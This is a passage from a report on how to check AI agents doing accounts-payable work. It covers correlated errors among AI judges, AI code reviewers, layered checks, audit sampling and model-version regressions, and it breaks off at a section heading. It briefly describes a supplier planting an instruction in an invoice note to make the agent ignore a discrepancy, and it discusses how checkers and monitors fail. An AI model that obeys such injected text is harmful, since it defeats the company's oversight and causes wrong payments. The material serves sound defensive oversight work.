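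In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did. Small models made different mistakes from the leading ones, so adding them doubled the effective number of independent judges. This didn't always improve the result, so a second checker needs to be accurate as well as different. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, but on a second dataset the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

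The effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that errors fell where a group of judges shared a bias towards replies in a certain position. The panel's effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority decisions became less reliable. Counting the errors that every checker misses is safer.

### From test questions to invoices and code

Invoices differ from test questions in ways that could make the overlap in models' errors smaller or larger. People disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes. A payables checker can also open the purchase order or the contract, which should help it find errors that a judge with only a question would miss. However,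 a model's training data won't include a particular company's rule that courier costs are charged to the department that ordered them. Without that rule, two models may both follow common practice and choose the same wrong account.

The closest published test to checking invoice fields comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check whether details such as colour or material matched the text of 12,726 product listings. The judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority verdict matched the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure is somewhat high because Scarinci and colleagues accepted a listing's existing label without human review when the majority agreed with it. An expert's check of 400 such cases implies that about 2.4% of those labels were wrong, which would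 reduce the panel's accuracy to roughly 93%.

The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in that sample, compared with a 9.1% error rate in Kohli's test, although a result of none in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The task was probably easier, because a listing usually states the product's colour. For the same reason, agreement between models in payables is likely to be better evidence about an invoice date than about an account code.

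In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI code reviewers on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before developers adopted the changes. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

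The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues built the test with equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, and the combined results depend on that split. Together, people and AI caught 82.1% of the bugs. Both missed the other 17.9%, compared with about 14% if their misses had been unrelated, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. That is far below the 0.56 among leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. The results still support pairing AI reviewers with people.

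The 82.1% figure is based on the assumption that people would find the same bugs after reading the AI's comments, but they might not. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The developers found no additional serious problems and saved no time. The test also didn't measure false alarms, although the best reviewer wrote about six comments on each change.

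AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code than on the open-source projects. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source code. Finding the rest required wider knowledge of the software or a trial run. A payables checker will have the same difficulty when an invoice is wrong under a contract the checker can't see.

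### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Checking entries is a narrower job than supervising another agent's decisions. In Project Vend, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop. Claudius lost money working alone, so Anthropic gave it an AI manager, Seymour Cash, with a tool for setting targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the manager also approved strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager struggled to exercise authority.

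Anthropic also gave Claudius other new tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods, so the AI manager may explain only part of the improvement. A fixed maximum discount in the payment system would have limited discounts without relying on a second agent's judgment. A company might still want an AI manager to set priorities, but this one experiment is weak evidence for letting it approve exceptions.

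### What each kind of checker misses

**The same model with a new prompt** is the easiest checker to set up. It can catch erratic errors, because an agent that treats one invoice differently on two runs must be wrong at least once. It is much less likely to catch errors the model makes consistently. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine models, their effective number barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.17. Asking them to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

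Better instructions can make a checker more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' test, prompting AI reviewers to explore the code more thoroughly improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. A company should improve its checker's instructions before paying for several agents.

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent is also a poor defence against deliberate attacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice note, telling the agent to ignore a discrepancy. They expect that text which fools the agent would usually fool a checker from the same model family.

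**Another vendor's model.** COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, and the evidence partly supports this. If 46% of misses have a shared cause and each checker misses 10% of errors, a second checker would still catch about half of the errors the first misses. In Amazon's test, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. All 21 verdicts cost about 2.3 cents a product, so cross-checking can be cheap when the text is short, but a code review by Claude Opus 5 cost almost $3.

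AI products from different brands may run on the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. The payables department should ask the vendor which model its checker runs on. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise against counting the checker as independent if the vendor won't say.

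The department can show the second model the agent's entry and ask whether it is right, or it can ask the model to choose an account from the original documents and then use a fixed rule to compare the two answers. The second method catches an error even when both models are wrong, as long as their answers differ. It also keeps the agent's explanation away from the checker, which is useful because Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of code.

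Some companies may want to save money by sending only doubtful cases to the second model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers with Jev, a cheap classifier that marks work against set criteria and reports its confidence. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be differences of taste, because people had to judge quality as well as facts. The arrangement saved money because the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

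A deterministic check applies a fixed rule without using a language model, so an instruction hidden in an invoice note can't make it accept a wrong total. But it covers only the conditions someone wrote into it. For example, a rule against repeated invoice numbers will pass duplicate invoices that suppliers reissue under new numbers. A rule that stops any invoice with the same supplier and amount as another in the past 60 days would catch most of these duplicates, but it would also stop legitimate recurring charges such as monthly rent.

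A rule can also check a poor proxy for what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe one firm's records of public web pages. Of 298 pages whose contents had changed, 294 were exactly as long as before, so a rule that compared only length would have missed almost every change.

Rules and AI checkers can miss an error if they read the same faulty data as the agent. Suppose a document reader stops after ten pages and the supplier's credit is on page eleven. The agent, a second model and an arithmetic rule can all accept the wrong total, because none of them receives page eleven. The department can reduce this risk by having the second model read the original file through different software and by comparing the number of pages at each stage. A person can also introduce a shared error, for example by misunderstanding a tax rule and writing the mistake into both the agent's instructions and the check.

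A clerk checking the work can use information that isn't in the file, for example by phoning the supplier or remembering that the warehouse moved last month. Clerks miss errors too, but their misses probably overlap less with an AI system's than another model's would, especially if they give their answer before seeing the AI's.

| Checker | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | Errors that vary between runs | The model's habits, hidden instructions that fool the agent |
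| Another vendor's model | Misreadings particular to one model | Errors that capable models share, company rules it doesn't have |
| Deterministic check | Amounts, duplicates, limits and bank details | Anything outside the rule, including plausible wrong accounts |
| Person | Unusual cases and facts outside the file | Rare or small errors, especially late in a long queue |

### Layers for the payables department

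Under the illustrative error profile, the agent makes 180 errors in a month's 10,000 invoices. It chooses 150 wrong accounts, pays 20 reissued invoices twice and enters 10 wrong amounts. At the profile's costs, these errors total $21,300, including $18,000 for the double payments.

Fixed rules are the first check because they cost little to run on every invoice. One rule compares each amount with the order and the delivery record. Another searches the past 60 days for the same supplier and amount, with exceptions for rent and other regular bills. A third compares the bank account with the supplier's approved details. Someone other than the author of the agent's instructions should write the rules. Suppose the rules catch 9 of the 10 wrong amounts and 16 of the 20 double payments, but none of the wrong accounts.

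A second vendor's model then chooses an account for each invoice without seeing the agent's choice. Suppose it also makes 150 errors, 75 of them on invoices the agent got wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong account on 60% of those 75, as in Kim and colleagues' four-option test, 45 errors pass unnoticed. Comparing the two models' choices catches the agent's other 105 errors. It also stops 75 invoices that the agent coded correctly but the second model got wrong.

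That makes 180 disagreements a month, or 9 a day, which a clerk can review instead of some of the low-confidence invoices. If she chooses the right account 90% of the time, she corrects about 95 of the agent's errors and turns about 8 correct entries into wrong ones. About 63 wrong accounts remain.

| Stage (illustrative) | Wrong amounts | Double payments | Wrong accounts | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
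| Agent alone | 10 | 20 | 150 | $21,300 |
| After fixed rules | 1 | 4 | 150 | $6,630 |
| After the second model and the clerk | 1 | 4 | 63 | $4,890 |

On these figures, the rules account for most of the savings, at $14,670 a month, even though they catch no wrong accounts. If they also stop 100 sound invoices and each takes a clerk five minutes to clear, the false alarms cost about $330 at $40 an hour. The second model saves another $1,740, but reviewing the disagreements takes 15 hours and costs $600. The model is therefore worth using in an ordinary month only if it costs less than about 11 cents an invoice.

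The second model could be far more useful in a month when the agent makes more errors than usual. If the agent misreads a new tax rule and the second model reads it correctly, a batch of 200 invoices should produce about 20 extra disagreements, and the department can stop the agent before it processes the next batch. If both models misread the rule, the department may still notice the error from the 24 random invoices that clerks code each day.

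The four remaining double payments cost $3,600, more than all the remaining wrong accounts. Supplier statements are probably a better way to find these double payments than another AI model. Many suppliers send a monthly statement of what they have billed and received, and comparing it with the ledger would show an overpayment even if every system inside the company had read the invoice the same way.

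The department should test its layers together before relying on them. Suppose the second model and the clerk each miss 30% of wrong accounts when tested alone. If their misses are independent, 9% of wrong accounts would get past both, or 18 in a test of 200 known errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% would get past both, or 39 errors. Running the same 200 errors through every layer in the test copy of the accounting system would show which estimate is closer.

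## Sampling agents' work after it is done

Testing the layers on 200 known errors shows how well they should work, but not how many errors got through last month, when the invoices may have included new suppliers and new rules. On the illustrative figures, 68 of the month's 10,000 invoices are still wrong after every check, though nobody in the department knows that number. Reviewers can estimate it by examining a random sample of finished invoices, with each invoice equally likely to be selected.

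### How many invoices to check

Suppose a share p of the finished invoices is wrong. One random invoice is right with probability 1 − p, and n random invoices are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. If the reviewer finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which such a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, np is about 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n.

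| Claim about the error rate | Clean random invoices that support it at 95% confidence | Wrong invoices the claim still allows, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | Almost 500 |
| Below 1% | 299 | Almost 100 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | Fewer than 10 |

These sample sizes hardly depend on the total number of invoices, unless the sample includes a large share of them. For a single month of 10,000 invoices, a sample of about 2,590 with no errors would support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. If an agent handled ten times as many invoices, the same claim would require a sample of about the same size, but it would allow ten times as many wrong invoices.

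Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject work whose error rate is within the limit. At the illustrative error rate of 0.68%, which is below the 1% limit, a random sample of 299 invoices would contain no errors only 13% of the time. To confirm an error rate close to its limit, a department needs a larger sample and a rule that allows some errors.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, gives an example that matches the first row of the table. An auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%, but two or more deviations would not support that conclusion. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, which gives an upper limit of about 7.7% for 60 items. With one deviation, the auditor would need 93 items to support "below 5%".

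Auditors commonly use samples of about this size or smaller. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large firms and found that the firms usually plan for no deviations when they test controls. Their sample sizes ranged from 22, for a 10% limit on the deviation rate at 90% confidence, to 59, for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, describes the traditional guidance as two tests of a monthly control, eight of a weekly one and 30 of a control that operates daily or more often. If all 30 tests are clean, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the deviation rate is below about 9.5%.

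Such limits can be reasonable when auditors want to learn whether people carried out a control. A manager may forget to record her approval of a correct payment, so the PCAOB expects errors in the accounts to be less common than lapses in the controls. An agent's wrong entries, however, are already errors in the accounts. If the department used a control-testing sample of 30 to check the agent's entries and found no errors, there could still be more than 900 wrong invoices a month.

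The sample size also depends on the confidence level. GAO (2026), in its manual for auditing federal agencies, asks for 95% assurance from tests of the accounts when the risk of a serious misstatement is high, 86% when it is moderate and 63% when it is low. If all of that assurance had to come from a sample with no errors, supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% would take 299, 196 or 99 items, respectively. The payables department might accept 63% for invoice amounts, which fixed rules also check, and require 95% for account codes.

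Two of the firms in Christensen and colleagues' survey said that when a sample contains an error, they can double the sample and accept the control if they find no more errors. For a first sample of 59, doubling the sample this way raises the chance of wrongly accepting a control with a 5% deviation rate only slightly, from 4.8% to 5.6%. Another firm said it typically doesn't extend the sample because it would probably find more deviations. That is a good reason to investigate an agent's error before drawing more invoices.

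### Whether clustered errors make sampling invalid

Some critics argue that larger samples won't help, because sampling assumes that errors are independent and agents' errors are not. MindBridge's *Why Sampling Breaks in Autonomous Finance* claims that sampling worked when people made mistakes independently, but becomes harder to defend when one faulty instruction or model update affects thousands of records. A sample may miss all of those records. MindBridge, which sells software for analysing financial transactions, recommends monitoring every transaction instead, although it accepts that sampling isn't "mathematically obsolete".

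A simple random sample does not depend on independent errors. By the end of the month, each invoice is either right or wrong, and the only thing left to chance is which invoices the reviewer draws. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 are wrong. Every possible set of 60 invoices is equally likely, and the number of sets that avoid all 200 errors is the same whether those errors come from one supplier, one afternoon or every part of the ledger. The chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them is

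(9,800 / 10,000) × (9,799 / 9,999) × … × (9,741 / 9,941), or about 30%

The calculation uses only the number of wrong invoices, so it gives the same result whether ten clerks made unrelated mistakes or one agent misread one rule.

This argument requires true random selection from the full period. The PCAOB requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, but it accepts "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items without a system while trying not to favour any. Christensen and colleagues mention evidence that auditors can struggle to pick unbiased samples this way. The risk is greater when errors cluster, because a reviewer who takes a handful of invoices from the top of a list may get them all from the same hour. Selecting items with random numbers from a spreadsheet avoids the problem and takes almost no effort.

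### Where clustering does cause trouble

**Sampling whole batches** gives much less information than sampling the same number of invoices independently. Suppose a reviewer chooses ten of the year's 600 batches at random and examines six invoices in each. If errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 60 invoices give about as much information as 17 independent ones (60 / 3.5). If the reviewer found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be roughly 16% instead of 5%.

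Examining more invoices from the same ten batches hardly helps. Even if the reviewer checked all 200 in each batch, the 2,000 invoices would provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Sampling by batch made sense when reviewers had to fetch paper files. An agent's records are electronic, so taking 60 invoices from 60 different batches takes little more work.

Sample results from one period can't safely be projected onto another, because the agent may have changed. Suppose the department checks 60 invoices a year, five from each month, and a model update raises the error rate to 20% in June alone, producing 2,000 wrong invoices. The chance that June's five include at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Checking fourteen a month raises the chance to about 96%, but requires 168 checks a year. A reviewer who finished sampling in May would catch none of the June errors.

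The same restriction applies to test results. *ASSERT* (2026), which uses simulated conversations to audit AI systems, warns that adding more conversations makes the estimate more precise only for the kinds of case the audit generates. Applying the result to real use requires a separate argument. An agent's low error rate on last year's invoices is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle invoices from a supplier who joined this month.

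**Small samples often miss small groups.** Suppose the agent mishandles 100 invoices, 1% of the total, and all 100 are in euros. A random sample of 60 will include none of them 55% of the time. MindBridge's warning is fair here, but because the group is small, not because its errors share a cause. A sample would miss 100 scattered errors just as often. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires a random sample of about 299 invoices. To find such groups with fewer checks, a reviewer has to choose invoices non-randomly.

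### One invoice from each group

An agent's consistency makes some faults easier to find. Suppose the department receives invoices in 60 layouts, and the agent always misreads the tax line in one of them, which accounts for 100 invoices a month. If the reviewer checks one invoice from each layout, the sample must include a misread one, whereas a random sample of the same size would miss the fault more than half the time.

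This method works less well with clerks, who may each treat a layout differently. Covering every combination of ten clerks and 60 layouts would take 600 checks.

The groups have to match the causes of the errors, which nobody knows in advance. Sensible groups to start with are suppliers, layouts, tax treatments, currencies, and periods before and after a change to the agent. One invoice can cover several groups, so an invoice in euros from a new supplier with a delivery charge would cover three. The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, a sample that is certain to include an error has only a 60% chance of revealing it.

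If the agent gets only half of a layout's invoices wrong, checking one invoice reveals the fault half the time, checking three reveals it 88% of the time, and checking five about 97%. Some faults are rarer. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task involving a change request, although all 32 runs counted as passes. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 87.5% of the time, and eight runs would all be clean about a third of the time. Several other tasks had eight clean runs, which is compatible with damage in up to 36.9% of runs. For tasks with 16 clean runs, the limit was 20.6%.

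The repeat runs in the agent's error profile can show which mistakes are consistent enough for this method. In the illustrative profile, the agent paid reissued invoices twice on all five runs, so one example of each kind of reissued invoice would probably expose the fault. To catch a mistake that appears in one run out of five, reviewers need several examples from every group.

### Testing an automated control once

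Auditors already rely on consistency when they test ordinary software. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, allows benchmarking for controls that are entirely automated. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline, and in later years can confirm that it hasn't changed instead of repeating the full test.

The PCAOB allows less testing of automated controls because they generally don't break down through human failure. Once an auditor has tested each situation that a fixed rule treats differently, such as a price that is too high or a missing delivery record, repeating those tests adds nothing. Christensen and colleagues found that the audit firms they studied sample automated controls less often than manual ones.

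Benchmarking requires the company to have effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed, and consider any other files it may depend on, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation. Benchmarking suits a control better if the control can be matched to a specific program that rarely changes and if the company has reliable records of when each version was compiled.

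The appendix doesn't discuss AI agents, so the comparison below is an inference from its conditions.

| What benchmarking relies on | Fixed matching rule | Agent that matches documents by interpreting them |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same result | Yes | Not reliably |
| The control corresponds to a definite program | Yes | Only in part, since behaviour also depends on instructions, tools and data |
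| Someone can show that nothing has changed | Yes, from program dates and change records | Possible if the vendor offers a fixed model version and the company records the whole configuration |
| Controls over changes and access work | The company can arrange this | The company can arrange its own, but depends on the vendor for the model |
| Related data stay sound | Usually easy to check | Harder, because any document the agent reads may affect the result |

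An agent could meet some of these conditions. The company can keep the model version fixed, let only two named people edit the instructions, and store a record of the configuration with every invoice. The PCAOB says that benchmarking works especially well when a vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code, because changes are then unlikely. That reasoning may not apply to a hosted AI model, because the vendor may update it at any time even though customers can't modify it.

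An agent's results can vary between runs even when its configuration is fixed, so one successful test can't establish a baseline. The company could instead test a random sample of invoices, where 299 clean results would support an error rate below 1%, and repeat the test after any change to the configuration. It would still need smaller samples in between, because the work changes too. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that stops working when credits appear in a file, because its designer assumed that all amounts would be positive. An agent tested only on bills may similarly fail when a supplier sends its first credit note.

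The standard sets no fixed interval for a new baseline. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) considers three years generally appropriate for ordinary automated controls, but excludes some high-risk areas such as revenue. Few agents are likely to go three years without a change, so a company has a practical reason to use fixed rules for as much of the matching as possible. Auditors may be able to test those rules once and use their samples to check the account codes, where the agent has to use judgment.

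### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A reviewer who wants to find as many errors as possible should look where they are likely, but the resulting sample makes the agent look worse than it is. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect by comparing fourteen ways of choosing test tasks on ten public tests of AI agents. The comparison used published results showing which tasks each agent had passed, but none of the methods used those results to choose tasks.

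The table compares three methods of choosing 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The first chooses tasks at random. The second sorts tasks into categories, by features such as software project and length, and takes one from each in turn. The third, which found the most failures, uses an AI model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty in advance and takes the hardest tasks.

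| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Failures found (median) | Error in the estimated success rate (median) | Cost of running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points | $45 |
| In turn from each category | 29.0 | 1.8 points | $47 |
| Hardest first, as rated by an AI model | 53.0 | 25.8 points | $80 |

Choosing hard tasks found almost twice as many failures as choosing at random. But an agent that fails 53 of 100 hard tasks appears to succeed only 47% of the time, whereas the typical agent succeeded on about 73% of the full set. The hard tasks also cost more to run. Across the ten tests, every difficulty-based method found more failures than random choice but estimated success rates less accurately.

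Sampling tasks from each category gave the lowest typical error on five of the ten tests, but it did much worse than random choice on a set of programming problems, where its error was 13.8 points compared with 4.2 for random choice. A plain average can mislead when it gives small and large categories equal weight. If the department checks one invoice from each of 60 layouts and finds one error, the average error rate is 1.7%. If that layout accounts for five invoices a month, the fault affects only 0.05% of the monthly total.

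The department can use both kinds of sample if it records each invoice's chance of selection. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing random samples with known probabilities for this reason. The daily review of 144 invoices already works this way. Over a month, clerks examine all 2,400 invoices that meet a risk criterion, such as a large amount or low confidence, and a random 480 of the other 7,600. To estimate the month's total errors, the department counts each error in the first group once and each error in the random sample about 16 times (7,600 / 480).

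Suppose the clerks find 60 errors among the 2,400 invoices and 3 among the 480. Adding the two groups together gives 63 errors in 2,880 invoices, or 2.2%. The weighted estimate is 60 + 3 × 15.8, or about 108 errors in 10,000, which is 1.1%. If the clerks catch only 60% of seeded errors in both groups, the estimate rises to about 108 / 0.6 = 180 errors, or 1.8%. This adjustment is as important as the weighting, because random sampling can't correct for errors that reviewers overlook.

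The three errors are also consistent with a wide range of totals, from about 10 to 140 errors in the 7,600 invoices, before any adjustment for missed errors. Checking the 2,400 risky invoices more closely would not narrow that range.

A cheaper idea is to have an AI grader check everything and use the human sample to correct the grader's result. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this in simulations that compared versions of coding agents. The basic method gave a 95% interval 19.8 percentage points wide, which was wider than the interval from the human sample alone. A refined method reduced the width to 14.2 points, only about 5% better than the human sample alone. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* explains that a grader's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may be wrong for another. A company that updates its agent should therefore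 measure its grader's error rates again before using the correction.

### Errors that nobody flagged

Without the random sample of 480, the department would know how many flags were justified but not how many errors went unflagged. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem for any system in which AI agents choose what a human expert sees.

In a hypothetical example, a conference receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers pass 200 of them to experts, who accept 120. The experts never see the other 800, which might include no acceptable papers or 800 of them. The AI reviewers may therefore have found all the acceptable papers or as few as 120 out of 920, which is 13%. Adding more AI reviewers that agree with each other doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because they may all overlook the same papers. Similarly, a payables department that checks only flagged invoices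 can't tell what share of the errors it has found.

Comparing what each reviewer found can narrow the range. Among papers that the third reviewer left out, the first and second each found 30 acceptable papers alone and 6 in common. The first found 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If it also found one in six of the acceptable papers the second missed, its other 30 came from a group of 180, and all three reviewers missed the remaining 150. Chang and Zhang treat 150 as a minimum because they assume that a paper found by one reviewer is at least as likely as others to be found by another. On that assumption, the three AI reviewers together found 120 of at least 270 acceptable papers, or at most 44%.

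The assumption fails when checkers specialise. A rule that looks for duplicate payments and a model that checks account codes will rarely find the same error, even if they miss few. The department should compare only checkers that look for the same kind of error, such as the second model and the clerk, who both choose an account.

A random sample of the items that no reviewer flagged doesn't require this assumption. In Chang and Zhang's example, experts would have to read 192 of the 800 unflagged papers to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, or 5% of all submissions, with 95% confidence. The sample doesn't need to grow when the conference adds more AI reviewers. Similarly, a payables department needs to sample unflagged invoices whether it has one checker or five, but the sample doesn't need to be larger with five.

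*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score to choose which of an AI system's decisions to audit. It aims to limit the share of all errors that go undetected while auditing as few decisions as possible. The guarantee holds even when errors cluster, because it doesn't require them to follow any particular pattern. But how much the method reduces auditing depends on how well the score predicts accuracy. If confidence has no relation to accuracy, limiting undetected errors to 10% of the total means auditing about 90% of decisions, or 9,000 invoices a month.

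### A monthly plan for the payables department

MindBridge is right that software can now test every transaction, so there is little reason to sample for faults that a rule can describe. At the end of the month, the department can search all 10,000 invoices for amounts paid twice in the past year, payments that exceed the approved invoices, and tax treatments that differ from the same supplier's previous invoice. Rules that run before payment may miss some of these because the later invoice or the supplier's statement hasn't arrived.

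The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement, either because the procedure was unsuitable or because the auditor didn't recognise the error. Comparisons with last year's figures and software that looks for unusual entries can also miss an error the agent has made since its first day. So people still have to compare some entries with the original documents.

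| Part of the plan (illustrative) | How the department chooses invoices | Invoices a month | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of everything | Runs fixed rules on all finished invoices | 10,000 | Finding faults that a rule can describe |
| Random sample | Gives every finished invoice the same chance | 100 | Estimating how many errors escaped all the checks |
| Unflagged sample | Draws at random from invoices that met no risk criterion | 480 | Estimating how many errors the criteria miss |
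| Targeted sample | Takes one from each layout, with extra ones where a rule or setting has changed | 60–100 | Finding shared causes |

The department has already planned most of this work. The unflagged sample is the 24 random invoices that clerks check each day. The random sample can be the 100 invoices that two clerks reprocess each month without seeing the agent's entries, if software picks them after every other check has finished. At five minutes an invoice, the targeted sample adds five to eight hours.

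A sample of 100 invoices is too small to judge a single month. At the illustrative error rate of 0.68%, half of such samples would contain no errors, and an error-free sample supports only the conclusion that the rate is below 3%. Over a year, the department would check 1,200 invoices and expect to find about eight errors, which would put the year's average error rate between roughly 0.3% and 1.3%. One bad month might not show in that average, so the department needs the targeted sample and the rules to detect sudden changes. Control charts, which plot results over time, can also help.

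Managers will want to see results before the year is over, but if they check the running total every week and stop sampling as soon as it looks good, the usual 95% limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time. They can fix the sample size in advance or use a confidence sequence, which *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends. A confidence sequence is a series of limits that stays valid however often someone checks it, but these limits are wider than those for a single check.

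These samples all start from finished work, so they cannot reveal an invoice that the agent never entered. The PCAOB advises auditors looking for omissions to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as later payments to suppliers. The department can choose 60 messages at random from the invoice inbox and trace each one to the ledger. If all 60 are there, the agent has probably dropped fewer than 5% of the messages in the inbox. For large suppliers, comparing the full monthly statement with the ledger is a more complete check.

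When any sample turns up an error, the clerk should find out why the agent made it before counting it as one error in 100. If the cause is a misread delivery charge, the department can search for every invoice with a delivery charge and count the wrong ones directly, which is more accurate than projecting from the sample. The department can then add invoices with delivery charges to the groups that the targeted sample covers next month.

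## Controlling changes and responding to errors

Some of the errors found in a sample will have started when somebody changed the agent. If one of ten payables clerks is replaced, the new clerk handles about a tenth of the invoices and the other nine work as before. A change to the agent's model affects all 500 invoices a day, because the agent is in effect a new worker with the old one's name, login and permissions. The error profile, the tests of the checkers and the sampling results are all based on the old model and may not apply to the new one.

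A new model is only partly comparable to a new employee. It works from the same written instructions, and the company can test it on last year's invoices before it handles live ones. Smaller changes also leave more of the earlier evidence valid.

| Change | What may now differ | Earlier evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The treatment of any invoice, and what the agent's stated confidence means | Tests of the fixed rules |
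| Reworded instruction | Mainly the invoices it concerns, but possibly others | Tests of the fixed rules and the document reader |
| Lower confidence threshold | Which invoices a person sees | The agent's own error rates |
| New document reader | The text that reaches the agent | Results for layouts that both readers handle identically |
| Updated supplier list | Invoices from suppliers whose details changed | Results for other suppliers |

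### What updates have changed

An update can make a model better on average and still break work that the old version did correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to small models that anyone can download. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions got 17 to 40 of those wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal, such as low confidence, that would identify these cases in advance, but none worked for every task and update. The models are much weaker than current agents, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often an update would cause errors in payables work. Even so, a higher average score is not enough to approve an update.

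An old fault can also reappear in a different form. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Among the founders it funded, an older DeepSeek model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have thought most of the bias had gone. Similarly, a payables agent that used to choose wrong accounts might start holding valid invoices instead, and a test that counted only wrong accounts would show an improvement.

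Staying on one version reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Facchini tested the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time. Nine measured effects, taken together, had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later found no further change. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the way it runs.

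Two smaller results also suggest that a model's behavior can change while its named version stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of Claude at its low-effort setting. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found an effect in a dated version of GPT-4o in May that did not appear in any of eight runs of the same test in June. The study attributes the change to an unannounced update, but that is an inference from very few runs.

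Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how such changes can happen. A fault sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong type of server, and a routine adjustment later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Two other faults overlapped with it, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent worse. One lowered the default reasoning effort, another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like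 a general, inconsistent decline.

### Introducing a change

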